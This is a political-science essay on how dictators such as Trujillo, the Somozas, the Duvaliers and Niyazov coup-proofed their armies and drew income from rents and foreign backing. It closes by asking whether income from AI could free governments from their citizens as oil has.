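No court or legislature could stop Trujillo or the Somozas, but their own soldiers could. A ruler needs armed men to put down rebels and frighten opponents, but a force strong enough to protect him can also remove him. According to Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, coups removed more than half of the over 500 leaders who lost power by irregular means, and over five times as many as rebellions did. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* gives a total of 491 coup attempts worldwide since 1950, about half of them successful, although people who expect to fail mostly don't try.

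Researchers call a ruler's measures against this danger coup-proofing. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) examines them in Saudi Arabia, Syria and Iraq. Many observers had wrongly expected the Iraqi army to overthrow Saddam Hussein after he lost the 1991 Gulf War. Most of the methods the paper describes also appear in the Caribbean, Nicaragua and Turkmenistan.

### The methods

The simplest method is to put relatives in command. Trujillo gave the army to his brother Héctor and the air force to his son Ramfis. A ruler's brother has more to lose from a coup than a career officer does, because the new government will probably jail or exile him too.

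A ruler never has enough relatives to fill his security forces. Quinlivan worked out the limit for Syria, whose president, Hafez al-Assad, relied on his own religious minority, the Alawites. They made up 12 per cent of the population, and men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 per cent of all Syrians. If every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, there would have been about 14 for every 1,000 inhabitants (1,000 × 0.12 × 0.114). The United States has slightly more than two police officers per 1,000, but a government facing internal conflict may need as many as 20, as in Northern Ireland. A family is far smaller than a sect, so relatives can fill only the posts from which a coup would start, such as the palace guard or the garrison of the capital. Relatives can also be disloyal. General José René Román, who headed Trujillo's armed forces in 1961, had married the dictator's niece, yet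 he joined the plot to kill him.

Outsiders have to fill the remaining posts, and the ruler makes their promotion depend on loyalty. In a professional army, a captain knows roughly what he must do to become a colonel. In *Vías de salida de los regímenes sultánicos*, the American political scientist Richard Snyder treats this predictability as one sign that an army still has some independence. He also looks at whether officers control their own supplies, whether they can share complaints, and whether the ruler can easily get rid of those he doubts. When the ruler hands out ranks himself, officers compete for his favour. He can also move them so often that none builds a following among the troops.

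Rulers purge the officers whom favours have not won over. In March 2002 Niyazov dismissed Muhammet Nazarov, the head of Turkmenistan's security service, along with other senior officers, and a court later sentenced Nazarov to twenty years in prison. His successor lasted about six months. Niyazov treated the men closest to him differently. Akmurad Rejepov, who ran the presidential guard, still held that job when Niyazov died. Purges also create a later danger, because the victims take their skills and contacts with them. Powell cites Philip Roessler's research on Africa, which found that ethnic purges made the expelled group less likely to attempt a coup but more likely to start an insurgency.

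Counterbalancing means setting up rival armed forces that report separately to the ruler, so that none can move against him without worrying about the others. Under Ramfis, the Dominican air force acquired its own infantry and tanks at the San Isidro base outside the capital, making it in effect a second army. From the late 1950s Trujillo also had a military intelligence service, the SIM, whose agents watched officers as well as civilians. Quinlivan found the same arrangement in the Middle East, where several agencies with overlapping duties watched the army and one another, and each reported separately to the leadership.

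Shared guilt and shared profit give the men who serve a ruler a reason to keep him in power, even if they dislike him. An officer who has killed for the ruler has reason to fear the next government, and one who has grown rich through him may lose his income when the ruler falls.

### The Somozas' National Guard

The Somozas relied heavily on guilt and profit, and hardly at all on rival forces. Nicaragua had one armed force, the National Guard, which served as both army and police. The United States and the Nicaraguan government agreed in 1927 to create it, partly to replace the armed followings of the two main parties. American Marine officers ran it until they left in January 1933, and the Somoza family held command from then until 1979.

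Somoza García made other officers share the blame for his most famous crime. On the night in February 1934 when guardsmen murdered Sandino, he gathered a group of officers and had them sign a paper accepting joint responsibility. After that, none of them could expose Somoza without implicating himself. Abelardo Cuadra, who was there, later described the meeting.

Events in 1947 showed that command of the Guard mattered more than the presidency. Somoza García had let an elderly politician, Leonardo Argüello, succeed him as president but kept command of the Guard. When Argüello tried to reduce Somoza's hold over the force, the Guard removed him less than a month into his term.

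After an assassin killed Somoza García in 1956, his son Luis became president and his son Anastasio, a West Point graduate, commanded the Guard. In the 1970s, Anastasio's half-brother José held a senior post in the Guard, and Anastasio's son, Anastasio Somoza Portocarrero, led its elite infantry training school (EEBI). The school's troops were the closest thing the family had to a counterweight to the rest of the Guard, but they were part of it.

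Official pay was modest, but the work offered other income. Under Somoza García the Guard came to control the railways, the post and telegraph, immigration and tax collection. Officers took payments from gambling houses, brothels and smugglers, and from people who needed permits. Command of a profitable district was therefore valuable, and the family decided who received it and for how long. An officer who became too popular might be retired or sent abroad.

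The Guard also lived apart from other Nicaraguans. Many guardsmen had separate housing, shops and medical care, and civilians often encountered them as policemen demanding money. Civilians came to hate the Guard as a result, which helped the Somozas up to a point, because guardsmen with few friends outside the force could expect little mercy if the family fell.

Before its final expansion in the late 1970s, the Guard had roughly 7,500 men in a country of about 2.5 million people, or about three for every 1,000 inhabitants. That is not far above Quinlivan's figure for American police, and the Guard also had to serve as an army. It could intimidate a mostly passive population, but it had few reserves if several towns rose at once. Corruption weakened it further. After an earthquake destroyed much of Managua in December 1972, discipline in the capital collapsed for a time as guardsmen left to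 look for their families or joined the looting.

### François Duvalier and the Tonton Macoutes

Duvalier inherited an army that was used to removing presidents. It had pushed out Élie Lescot in 1946 and Dumarsais Estimé in 1950. Within about six months of taking office, Duvalier dismissed General Antonio Kébreau, the army chief who had overseen the September 1957 election that Duvalier won.

In July 1958 three exiled Haitian officers and five Americans landed by boat, drove to the capital and seized the army's main barracks, next to the presidential palace. Soldiers and armed civilians killed all eight the next day. Because eight men had come so close to overthrowing him, Duvalier moved much of the army's weaponry into the palace, separated the palace guard from the rest of the army, and built up the gangs of armed supporters that had already begun terrorising his opponents.

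Haitians called these men Tonton Macoutes, after a bogeyman who carries off naughty children in a sack. In 1962 the government officially named them the Volunteers for National Security. The army had about 5,000 men, and by the early 1960s the militia was probably around twice that size. Later estimates vary enormously, partly because it is unclear how to count the many people who held a membership card but seldom carried a gun.

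Most Macoutes received no salary. They got a weapon, some status and freedom to extort money from their neighbours, so the militia cost Duvalier little. He recruited peasants, the urban poor, local officials and Vodou priests, which gave him informants in villages where the army had little presence. The militia also gave a share in his power to some of the black Haitians he claimed to champion.

Duvalier meanwhile weakened the army. He closed the military academy in 1961, although Quinlivan lists professional skill in the regular forces among the common features of coup-proofed states. He promoted junior officers over their superiors and purged the army repeatedly. In June 1967 he had nineteen officers shot at Fort Dimanche, the regime's most feared prison. By the usual account, he attended and made fellow officers form the firing squad so that they shared the guilt.

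The militia could also have become a threat. Its first chief, Clément Barbot, grew powerful enough to alarm Duvalier, who imprisoned him in 1960 and released him the following year. Barbot then took up arms against the president, and government forces killed him in July 1963. Duvalier avoided giving any later Macoute leader as much power, and local chiefs looked to Duvalier personally for protection.

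### What the two approaches cost later

Snyder distinguishes two ways of neutralising an army. A ruler can sideline it by giving most of the violent work to a loyal militia, as François Duvalier did. Or he can corrupt and divide it while still depending on it for internal control. Snyder's example of the second is Mobutu, who rotated and purged his officers, exploited ethnic and regional tensions among them, and let his soldiers prey on civilians. The Somozas resemble Mobutu more than they resemble Duvalier, and Snyder places Nicaragua with Zaire among the countries whose armies could not act independently against the ruler.

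Sidelining the army makes a coup harder in the short run, but it gives officers little reason to stay loyal if the regime begins to fall. They come to think that the army can outlast the ruler, particularly if he hands power to a son whose ability they doubt. Snyder calls regime members who think this way soft-liners. The militia's crimes may also leave the army with a fairly clean reputation. During the protests of 1986, some Haitians shouted "long live the army", although earlier Haitian armies had a long record of overthrowing governments.

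Corruption ties the army's fate to the ruler's. Soldiers who have robbed and killed civilians for years cannot easily present themselves as the nation's rescuers. This lowers the risk of a coup but also removes the people who might have pushed the ruler out and negotiated a transition. Moderate opponents who find no allies in the army may turn to revolutionaries, as Nicaraguan business leaders eventually did.

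Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* helps explain the difference. It argues that an army can betray a dictator by staging a coup or by refusing to defend him against an uprising. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has less reason to save the ruler. The Somozas made both kinds of betrayal less attractive by corrupting the Guard, while Duvalier's method protected him mainly against coups.

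Snyder's contrast fits Haiti and Nicaragua well, but he developed it from a handful of countries and already knew how their regimes had ended. Haiti's case is also more complicated than the contrast suggests. Jean-Claude Duvalier's government created a new army battalion, the Leopards, in 1971 and partly restored the regular forces. The army's ability to act in 1986 may owe as much to these changes as to the years when it was sidelined.

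### Does counterbalancing work?

Case histories alone cannot show whether dividing the armed forces protects a ruler, because historians tend to study rulers who divided their forces and survived. The American political scientist Erica De Bruin tried to avoid this problem by including failures. She explains in *6+1 Questions* (2021) that she used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. She found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had security forces outside military command as counterweights.

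Keeping several separate armed forces may protect a ruler from coups in two ways. Their commanders seldom meet, so plotters may find it hard to recruit all of them in advance. Members of a presidential guard or militia also have a reason to resist a coup, since a new government might disband them. *Preventing Coups d’état* (De Bruin, 2018) examined sixteen coup attempts in detail, twelve of which failed, and concluded that this incentive to resist mattered more. The incentive depends on armed people having jobs and privileges to defend, which automated forces would not have.

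Guards may also protect the ruler physically. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews, 2025), a study of coups from 1950 to 2017, found that plotters were more likely to succeed if they captured the leader, and less likely to capture a leader who had already created a presidential guard.

However, counterbalancing did not reduce the number of coup attempts, and the risk of an attempt was higher in the year after a ruler created a new counterweight. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014) notes that officers value their monopoly of force and resent rival bodies, and that earlier writers even listed the nicer uniforms of presidential guards among the reasons for coups. Resentment may not be the whole explanation, because a ruler who already fears a coup is more likely to create a new force. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* points out that De Bruin could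 not rule out that this accounts for the pattern.

New militias and intelligence services were followed by more coup attempts in the next year, while new presidential guards and militarised police were not. Duvalier therefore took one of the riskier options when he created a militia. He may have kept power because he was disarming the army at the same time.

*The Myth of Coup-Proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, offers evidence that coup-proofing measures give rulers more time without lowering the underlying risk of a coup. Plotters struck soon after a change of power or when a very long-serving ruler began to look like a lame duck. This is compatible with De Bruin's finding that fewer attempts succeed, but it suggests that a long reign is not proof that the danger has gone.

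Armed counterweights also carry a risk of civil war. De Bruin found that attempted coups were more likely to escalate into civil war where a counterweight existed. One of her comparisons is from the Dominican Republic, where a coup in 1963 was bloodless. But in 1965, four years after Trujillo's death, rebel soldiers fought loyalists from San Isidro, the base his son had built up, and the country fell into civil war. *States, the security sector, and the monopoly of violence* (2013) reports a similar association between pro-government militias and civil war.

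Powell's study of authoritarian regimes between 1971 and 2011 found that heavy coup-proofing went with a considerably higher chance of civil war when the risk of a coup was high, but made no difference when that risk was low. Powell argues that rulers who badly neglect their army usually still have some well-armed units, and that what matters is whether they dare to send those units away from the capital. In Iraq in 2014, as many as 30,000 regular soldiers reportedly fled from about 800 Islamic State fighters. That August, amid rumours of a coup, Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki deployed elite troops around Baghdad to protect his own position.

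Saddam Hussein had made the opposite choice in the 1980s, when Iranian troops came within about 100 kilometres of Baghdad. He relaxed the controls on his officers, trained the Republican Guard properly and sent most of it to the front, where it fought well. Coup-proofing had damaged Iraq's fighting ability, but a ruler who feared the enemy more than he feared his own officers could undo some of the damage.

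Rival forces also compete for money. Powell (2014) argues in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* that counterbalancing weakens a country's military by diverting resources. Duvalier could accept this because Haiti had no war to fight. A weaker military becomes dangerous when the main threat comes from outside the regime. Geddes and colleagues find that military strongmen lose power to insurgents, popular uprisings or invaders more often than military juntas or civilian dictators. Two of Quinlivan's model regimes ended that way. American-led forces overthrew Saddam in 2003, and rebels drove out Hafez al-Assad's son in 2024.

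### The guardianship dilemma

Political scientists call the underlying problem the guardianship dilemma. In its usual form, a serious threat forces the ruler to strengthen his army, and the stronger army is more likely to overthrow him. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this reasoning leaves out the fact that a general who seizes power must then face the same threat.

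In their model, a ruler chooses a general and decides how many resources, *m*, to give him. If the general's competence is *θ*, the army's effective strength is *s* = *θm*. The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability *s*/(*s* + 1). An outside threat of strength *T* then arrives, and the army defeats it with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). The threat comes from outside the government, so it can be a foreign army or a domestic rebellion.

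A general who stays loyal and defeats the threat keeps the benefits of his present position, *b*. If he takes power and then defeats it, he gets 1, the full value of ruling. A coup costs him *c* whether or not it succeeds, and he gets nothing from a defeat. His expected payoffs are therefore:

- loyalty: *b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*)
- a coup: *s*/(*s* + 1) × *s*/(*s* + *T*) − *c*

Rearranging these shows that he stays loyal whenever

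*T* ≥ (*s*/*c*) × [*s*/(*s* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)]

Suppose *b* is 0.25 and *c* is 0.30, the values McMahon and Slantchev use in their graphs. If the army has strength 4 and the ruler's defences have strength 1, a coup would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Against a threat of strength 1, loyalty is worth 0.20 to the general and a coup 0.34, so he rebels. Against a threat of strength 4, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup only 0.10, so he stays loyal. The army is equally strong in both cases, but the larger threat leaves the general only an even chance of surviving to enjoy power.

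McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a ruler who knows how large the threat is can always avoid a coup. He can fund the army at a level where the general prefers to stay loyal, though this may leave it weaker than the threat requires. In their model, coups become possible when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a serious threat and funds the army accordingly risks a coup if the threat turns out to be small. If he expects a small threat, the general stays loyal, but the army is unprepared for a larger one.

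This would help explain why other researchers have found fewer coups during wars and international crises, when everyone can see the danger. Those researchers offer different explanations, such as the difficulty of plotting while troops are at the front, and the coup figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

McMahon and Slantchev also dispute the common view that dictators must choose between loyal officers and competent ones. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2011 that a ruler may prefer a less able subordinate, because an able one can tell when he would gain from betrayal. McMahon and Slantchev reply that competence, unlike weapons, costs the ruler nothing, so he should pick the ablest general from a group that benefits from his rule and limit the general's resources if necessary.

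McMahon and Slantchev draw their evidence from Iraq. If Saddam had valued competence only during the war with Iran, he should have removed his proven commanders once it ended in 1988. McMahon and Slantchev listed 27 members of the wartime high command and tried to find out what happened to each of them after the war. Eleven kept the same position, eight were promoted, two died, two retired and four could not be traced. Even if Saddam had purged all four untraced men, he would have kept 19 of the 25 survivors, or 76 per cent.

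That is good evidence against the idea that dictators always prefer fools, but it covers only one country and a few years after the war. François Duvalier is hard to explain in the same way, since he closed the academy and shot experienced officers. The model allows for a ruler who sees so little outside danger that he would rather have no general. McMahon and Slantchev set this case aside as unlikely, but it is probably the closest to Duvalier's position.

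The model also treats the ruler's own defences as fixed, although counterbalancing is meant to strengthen them. If their strength rises from 1 to 4 in the example above, a coup succeeds only half the time. The value of a coup to the general then falls to 0.10 even when the threat is small, so he stays loyal. But this works only if the men in the second force are loyal. They have weapons and ambitions too, as Duvalier discovered with Barbot, so part of the danger shifts from the army to a force closer to the ruler.

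## Income and foreign backing that freed rulers from their own societies

Rival armies, spies and loyal generals cost money, and most governments raise it by taxing people who can resist. Merchants can hide what they earn, farmers can plant less, and both can ask for a say in how the government spends their taxes. The government also has to leave them enough freedom to earn something worth taxing. A ruler who gets his income from a mine, a pipeline or a foreign treasury needs far fewer taxpayers, so he has less reason to bargain with businesses or political parties.

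Chehabi and Linz think a sultanistic ruler's survival depends on this freedom from coalitions. They argue that in a complex society he can last only if he controls large resources from industries that need no big modern workforce or class of entrepreneurs. Oil is the obvious example, because foreign companies can pump it with few local workers. Mobutu lived off a percentage of Zaire's copper export sales. Sugar employs many more people, but cane is worthless until it is milled, mills are expensive, and most of the sugar leaves the country through customs. Whoever controls the mills and customs therefore has power over the growers.

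### What Trujillo owned and how he got it

Trujillo made money from the state before he ran it. In 1929, when Trujillo commanded the army, President Vásquez received complaints that it was paying inflated prices for clothing and weapons. Vásquez ignored them because he wanted Trujillo's support to stay in office, according to the Museo de la Resistencia's *The myth of the Dominican industry* (2017). As president, Trujillo evicted landowners, forced others to sell productive estates for very little and occupied his opponents' property. Thousands of prisoners worked the land without pay.

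Many of Trujillo's companies had customers who could not refuse to buy. Employers had to insure their workers against accidents, and his San Rafael company sold the insurance. Municipal rules required people to paint the fronts of their houses every year, which kept his paint factory busy. His shoe factory made boots for the army and police, and the government banned barefoot peasants from entering the cities so they would have to buy shoes.

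Public employees had to join the Dominican Party and give it 10 per cent of their salaries. A finance company bought their monthly pay in advance at a 5 per cent discount, equivalent to about 85 per cent annual interest on a full month's advance. Trujillo's brother-in-law managed the business that sold the government its hardware and building materials. Trujillo had a monopoly on distributing salt. He also controlled the sale of milk and meat in the capital, supplying them from his own estate.

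In 1933 Trujillo exempted new industries from all taxes if they made goods the country did not yet produce, and soon afterwards he began building a peanut oil factory. When the Second World War made imports scarce, he and his family took over the trade in everyday goods and set up shipping and air transport companies. The American embassy reported in 1944 that Dominicans could not start a business of any significant size without sharing the profits with Trujillo or his associates. He also took over established businesses. He forced the shareholders of the largest tobacco company to sell to him, as the Academia Dominicana de la Historia records, and by 1961 his family held 72 per cent of it.

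After the war Trujillo's profits came to about $10 million a year, and he used his wealth to enter the sugar industry, where Americans owned most of the mills. He bought five mills from the West Indies Sugar Company for almost $36 million and spent over $25 million building two more, including Río Haina, which his government called the largest in the world. According to *Rafael Leonidas Trujillo*, an online history of his mills, a private company sold Río Haina to a state bank in November 1953, and the bank sold it to another sugar company eleven months later. The mill ended up with Azucarera Haina, which Trujillo's family owned outright.

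In 1953 his government also bought the main electricity company from its American owners for $13.5 million. From then on his factories paid almost nothing for power, so the state was in effect subsidising them.

Estimates of how much of the Dominican Republic Trujillo owned by 1961 vary with the measure used. The Museo de la Resistencia uses capital invested in industry, while Hartlyn's chapter on Trujillo in Chehabi and Linz's book uses production and jobs. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*, written in February 1961, gives figures for sugar and for Trujillo's personal wealth.

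| What the estimate measures | Trujillo's share or holding | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital invested in industry | 51 per cent, with his relatives | Museo de la Resistencia |
| Industrial production | Nearly 80 per cent | Hartlyn |
| Sugar-producing properties | About 60 per cent | Rusk |
| Best arable land | Over 50 per cent, with relatives and associates | Museo de la Resistencia |
| Labour force | 45 per cent in his firms, and another 15 per cent employed by the state | Hartlyn |
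| Personal fortune | Around $500 million, much of it in liquid holdings abroad | Rusk |

The two figures for industry are hard to reconcile. If 51 per cent of the capital produced 80 per cent of the output, each dollar invested in Trujillo's factories produced almost four times as much as a dollar invested in anyone else's. Captive customers and cheap electricity would have raised his output, but probably not by that much. Hartlyn's figure may include companies that Trujillo dominated without owning them.

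The museum's 51 per cent also slightly overstates what the family owned. It seems to include all the capital of companies in which the family had a majority, although outsiders held up to a third of some of them. Counting only the family's own shares gives 48 or 49 per cent. Both figures leave out his farms and cattle.

The employment figure looks high for a country where most people still lived in the countryside and many farmed for themselves. It is more plausible if it covers only wage workers.

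Even by the lower estimates, other Dominican businessmen owned very little. The Museo de la Resistencia puts their share of industrial capital at 7 per cent and that of foreigners, mostly Americans, at 42 per cent. Such a small group could hardly finance an opposition party or pressure Trujillo by closing its factories. Chehabi and Linz add that insecure property discourages long-term investment, so a ruler of this kind also holds back the economy he exploits. That mattered less to Trujillo than it would have to a ruler who depended on taxing other people.

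### Earthquake relief, stolen aid and gas money

The first Somoza built his fortune in much the same way. Country Studies' *The Somoza Era, 1936-74* describes how his government confiscated German properties and then sold them to him and his family at very low prices. He came to own sugar mills, rum distilleries, the national airline and the country's only pasteurised milk plant.

The earthquake of December 1972 gave Anastasio Somoza Debayle another source of money, because foreign governments and banks were paying to rebuild Managua. Somoza made himself head of the reconstruction committee. *De-centring Managua* (Lee 2015) describes how the government fenced off the ruined centre and built a new city around it. American planners hoped that dispersing the city would also disperse political power, but Somoza kept control of the process, and anyone who knew where the new districts would go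 could buy the land first.

Chehabi and Linz report that Somoza bought cheap land outside the city and sold it to the national housing institute for a hundred times what he had paid. The institute paid with an American relief grant, but nobody built any houses there. Time reported that he also set up a company with a monopoly on paving stones for the capital's new roads.

GAO's *Nicaragua* (1977), an audit for the US Congress, found less wrong. It reviewed about $143 million in grants and loans, and mainly criticised delays and poor maintenance. Builders put up houses in the Las Américas project, but many still lacked indoor bathrooms more than three years later. The audit did not cover the first weeks of emergency relief, when the National Guard took over distribution and rumours of theft began. Lee found that the American embassy admitted some aid had gone astray but blamed the chaos after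 the earthquake.

The government also relied on outside money. According to GAO, American and international agencies provided about $59 million a year between fiscal years 1973 and 1976, while taxes brought in about $119 million in 1973 and $165 million in 1974. The government gave industry generous income tax exemptions, ran a deficit of about $110 million in 1975 and borrowed from commercial banks abroad. Foreign money let Somoza put off raising taxes on Nicaraguan businesses, but it left the country with growing debts.

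Jean-Claude Duvalier had foreign aid, which grew greatly after his father's death, but no oil and no sugar industry comparable to Trujillo's. On 5 December 1980 the International Monetary Fund granted Haiti $22 million. PBS's *Haiti* (2009) reports that $20 million left the government's bank accounts soon afterwards, and that a cable to the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, said about $4 million may have gone to the Tonton Macoutes, the regime's armed men. If the cable was right, international lenders were helping to pay for them.

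JURIST's *The Failure of Illicit Asset Recovery* (2016) reports that an accounting after Duvalier fled found that nearly $504 million of public money had ended up in foreign accounts. Later governments had reason to claim as much as possible, but a total of this size is plausible because the World Bank reported in 1976, while he was still in power, that it could not account for $45.5 million of a single year's revenue. The $504 million was more than one and a half times Haiti's exports for fiscal 1984, which Multinational Monitor (1985) gives as $319 million. Real wages that year were about a fifth lower than in 1971.

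Niyazov had much more money. Turkmenistan expected to earn over $2 billion from gas in 2006. *It's a Gas* (2006), a report by Global Witness, a British group that investigates corruption in the natural resource trade, traced where the country's gas revenue went. Half went into a Foreign Exchange Reserve Fund, a quarter into an Oil and Gas Development Fund, and a quarter back into the industry, leaving almost nothing for the national budget. The IMF estimated that 75 to 80 per cent of central government operations took place outside the budget.

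Global Witness estimated that Niyazov controlled over $3 billion abroad, about $2 billion of it in the reserve fund at Deutsche Bank in Frankfurt. Khudaiberdy Orazov, a former central bank head who had become an opposition leader in exile, put the total at $2.8 billion. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development had estimated the country's foreign reserves at $2.6 billion in 2004, so the size of the sum is fairly well established.

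Control of the money is more disputed. Deutsche Bank denied that Niyazov controlled the account it held, but Orazov replied that he had needed Niyazov's written permission for every transaction, according to GlobalCapital's *Deutsche Bank under renewed pressure on Turkmen loans*. The money legally belonged to the state, but that made little practical difference if nobody could spend it without Niyazov's permission.

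Niyazov spent part of the money on marble apartment blocks, palaces and golden statues. The government also provided free water, gas and salt, which helped keep people quiet. Yet in 2004 he admitted that many public employees had gone unpaid for at least six months, and early in 2006 the government reportedly cut or abolished the pensions of 400,000 people. The foreign ministry called the reports a distortion. A government that relied on its citizens' taxes would have had more reason to worry about their anger.

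### What Washington gave and what it got

Niyazov's gas could reach Ukraine, his main customer, only through pipelines that Russia's Gazprom controlled. Middlemen carried the gas, took part of it as payment and resold it in Europe for up to four times the price. The other three countries similarly depended on the United States as a market and a source of aid and arms.

The most valuable American favour to Trujillo was the right to sell sugar to the United States, which bought fixed quotas from chosen countries at well above the world price. In 1961 the Dominican Republic stood to receive part of the quota that Cuba had lost after Fidel Castro's revolution. Secretary of State Dean Rusk calculated that this extra share, 466,000 tons for the last nine months of the year, would bring in $22.6 million more than the same sugar would fetch on the world market. Trujillo owned 60 per cent of the sugar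 properties, so if the extra money were divided according to ownership, he would have received over $13 million.

The Somozas received military and economic aid. In the 1960s the American aid agency gave the National Guard's police units uniforms and small arms, partly to make Managua look less like a city under military occupation. It also advised Somoza to create a women's police unit to soften his government's image.

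In return the rulers offered stability, anticommunism and military help. Trujillo paid off his country's foreign debt, welcomed American investors and sided with Washington in the Second World War and the Cold War. The State Department's *Dominican Republic* notes that he also let the United States have a missile tracking station on the northeast coast. In 1961 the Somozas let the Cuban exiles bound for the Bay of Pigs sail from a Nicaraguan port. In January 1962 Haiti provided a vote that Washington needed to exclude Cuba from the Organization of American States, and its foreign minister obtained a promise of American aid in exchange.

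Trujillo also tried to influence American politics. He had 54 consulates in the United States, more than any other country had, and he bought newspaper advertisements and planted stories with friendly journalists, according to *Eisenhower and the Overthrow of Rafael Trujillo* (Rabe, 1986). During his last five years in power he reportedly spent over $5 million bribing members of Congress. The reports are hard to verify, but President Eisenhower took them seriously. In 1960 Eisenhower could not persuade the agricultural committees of Congress to abolish the Dominican sugar quota, so he taxed the sugar instead. He suspected that some key committee members were taking Dominican money.

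For this reason Chehabi and Linz reject the idea that such rulers were American puppets, saying it is often unclear who was manipulating whom. Trujillo also tried threats. Henry Dearborn's *Telegram From the Consulate General in the Dominican Republic* (1961) reported rumours that Trujillo would expropriate American property and turn to the Soviet bloc if he lost the extra sugar quota. Businessmen who worked with the regime thought he was bluffing, because he still had his basic quota and other exports to protect. Both sides could threaten to end the relationship, but Trujillo had more to lose if it ended.

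### Why a ruler might want fewer supporters

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues offered a general account of how rulers share out their income. Their term for everyone with a formal part in choosing the leader is the selectorate. It includes the winning coalition, the people whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. He can reward the coalition with private goods, such as cash and licences, or with public goods, such as roads and honest courts, which benefit everyone. A ruler who needs only a few hundred supporters can make each of them rich, but if he needs millions, private payments to each will be tiny and public goods are a better way to please them.

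Private payments also become more effective when supporters fear losing them. A rival may promise them more money, but once in power he will choose the coalition that suits him and may leave them out. If the coalition has *W* members and the selectorate has *S*, each defector's chance of a lasting place is roughly *W*/*S*. The lower that chance, the less the current ruler has to pay for loyalty.

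An invented example shows how this works. A ruler has $10 million a year, which he can give to supporters or keep. He needs 100 supporters out of a selectorate of 1,000, and everyone thinks ten years ahead. In his first year, a challenger can offer the whole $10 million to 100 defectors, or $100,000 each. In each of the next nine years, a defector has a one in ten chance of belonging to the new ruler's coalition and receiving the normal payment, *p*. The present ruler keeps a supporter's loyalty if

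10*p* ≥ 100,000 + 9 × 0.1 × *p*

The smallest payment that meets this condition is about $11,000 a year. The ruler spends $1.1 million on his coalition and keeps the other $8.9 million.

| Supporters needed | Selectorate | Chance of a place under a new ruler | Yearly payment to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 per cent | $11,000 | $1.1 million |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5 per cent | $21,000 | $1.05 million |
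| 100 | 200 | 50 per cent | $18,200 | $1.8 million |
| 100 | 100 | 100 per cent | $100,000 | $10 million |

Halving the coalition almost doubles each payment but barely changes the total cost. Shrinking the selectorate makes loyalty more expensive, because each supporter becomes harder to replace. In the last row, defectors risk nothing, so the ruler has to give away everything. This helps explain why a ruler might keep a large pool of people hoping for his favour, and why he might dismiss ministers often enough to remind the rest how many people want their jobs.

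Geddes and colleagues agree that a dictator's essential supporters are crucial, but they think selectorate theory relies too heavily on counting them. A junta and a personal dictator may have coalitions and selectorates of the same size, even though only the junta's members can restrain their leader. The coalition's interests also matter. If officers from one ethnic group replace officers from another, policy may change completely while the numbers stay the same. Geddes and colleagues also object that the theory treats the sizes of the coalition and the selectorate as fixed for each type of regime, so it cannot explain how one type turns into another.

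The objection about restraint applies especially to sultanistic rule. In the example, supporters trust the ruler to pay them for ten years. Trujillo's and Niyazov's supporters had no such assurance, because each ruler could dismiss or jail them without giving a reason. If loyalty no longer guarantees that supporters will keep their positions, a rival's offer becomes more attractive.

### When the circle becomes too small

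In the theory, *W* is the number of supporters a ruler actually needs. A real ruler has to guess this number, and outside income can lead him to guess too low. If he does, he stops rewarding people whose opposition can still hurt him.

Somoza seems to have made this mistake after the 1972 earthquake, when he moved into business that had been open to other wealthy families and cut them out of the profits while they still had money, newspapers and contacts abroad. Until then he had left parts of the economy to them, and a pact had guaranteed the Conservative Party seats in the legislature in exchange for its cooperation. Time concluded that he eventually lost the support of the business elite because of his greed. Some of these families later joined the revolt against him.

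Trujillo had excluded most Dominican businessmen much earlier, which gave them a motive to rebel, but for thirty years most of them had no safe opportunity. In 1961 Rusk described the underground opposition as business, student and professional people. Dearborn thought that 80 to 90 per cent of literate Dominicans opposed the dictator, although his best sources were probably dissidents themselves. But he thought most of these people were not even considering action, because they feared the police and had lived under Trujillo for so long.

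Outside income is also risky because outsiders can stop paying. Turkmen gas exports fell to a record low in 1998, and the United States eventually withdrew its support from Trujillo, Somoza and Duvalier. Money already in foreign banks can sustain a ruler through a bad year, but it also makes exile more comfortable for his family. His soldiers and local officials have no such accounts, so they may doubt that he will stay to defend them.

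### Would income from AI work like oil?

Some writers argue that AI could free many governments from depending on their citizens, as oil revenue has freed some. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most productive work, a government could tax the systems' owners and would have less reason to keep the population educated or content. This could happen without anyone planning to seize power.

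Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments that depend on oil revenue often invest little in their people, because the people contribute little to that revenue. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that depend on automated labour to do the same. This is a prediction, since no government yet depends mainly on income from AI.

Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a study that followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did begin to hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and kept more of the profits. If they are right, oil's effect depends on who collects the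 money. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it remained a democracy, whereas Niyazov took control of a gas industry in Turkmenistan that no court or parliament could inspect. By the same reasoning, AI income would be most dangerous in countries where one person already controls the treasury.

The comparison between AI and oil has a serious flaw for a small dictatorship. Oil lies under the ruler's territory, and foreigners pay him for it. AI systems can run almost anywhere, so a poor country has no obvious advantage in selling what they produce. If the same automated services are available everywhere, their price may fall, and most of the profit may go to whoever owns the chips and models.

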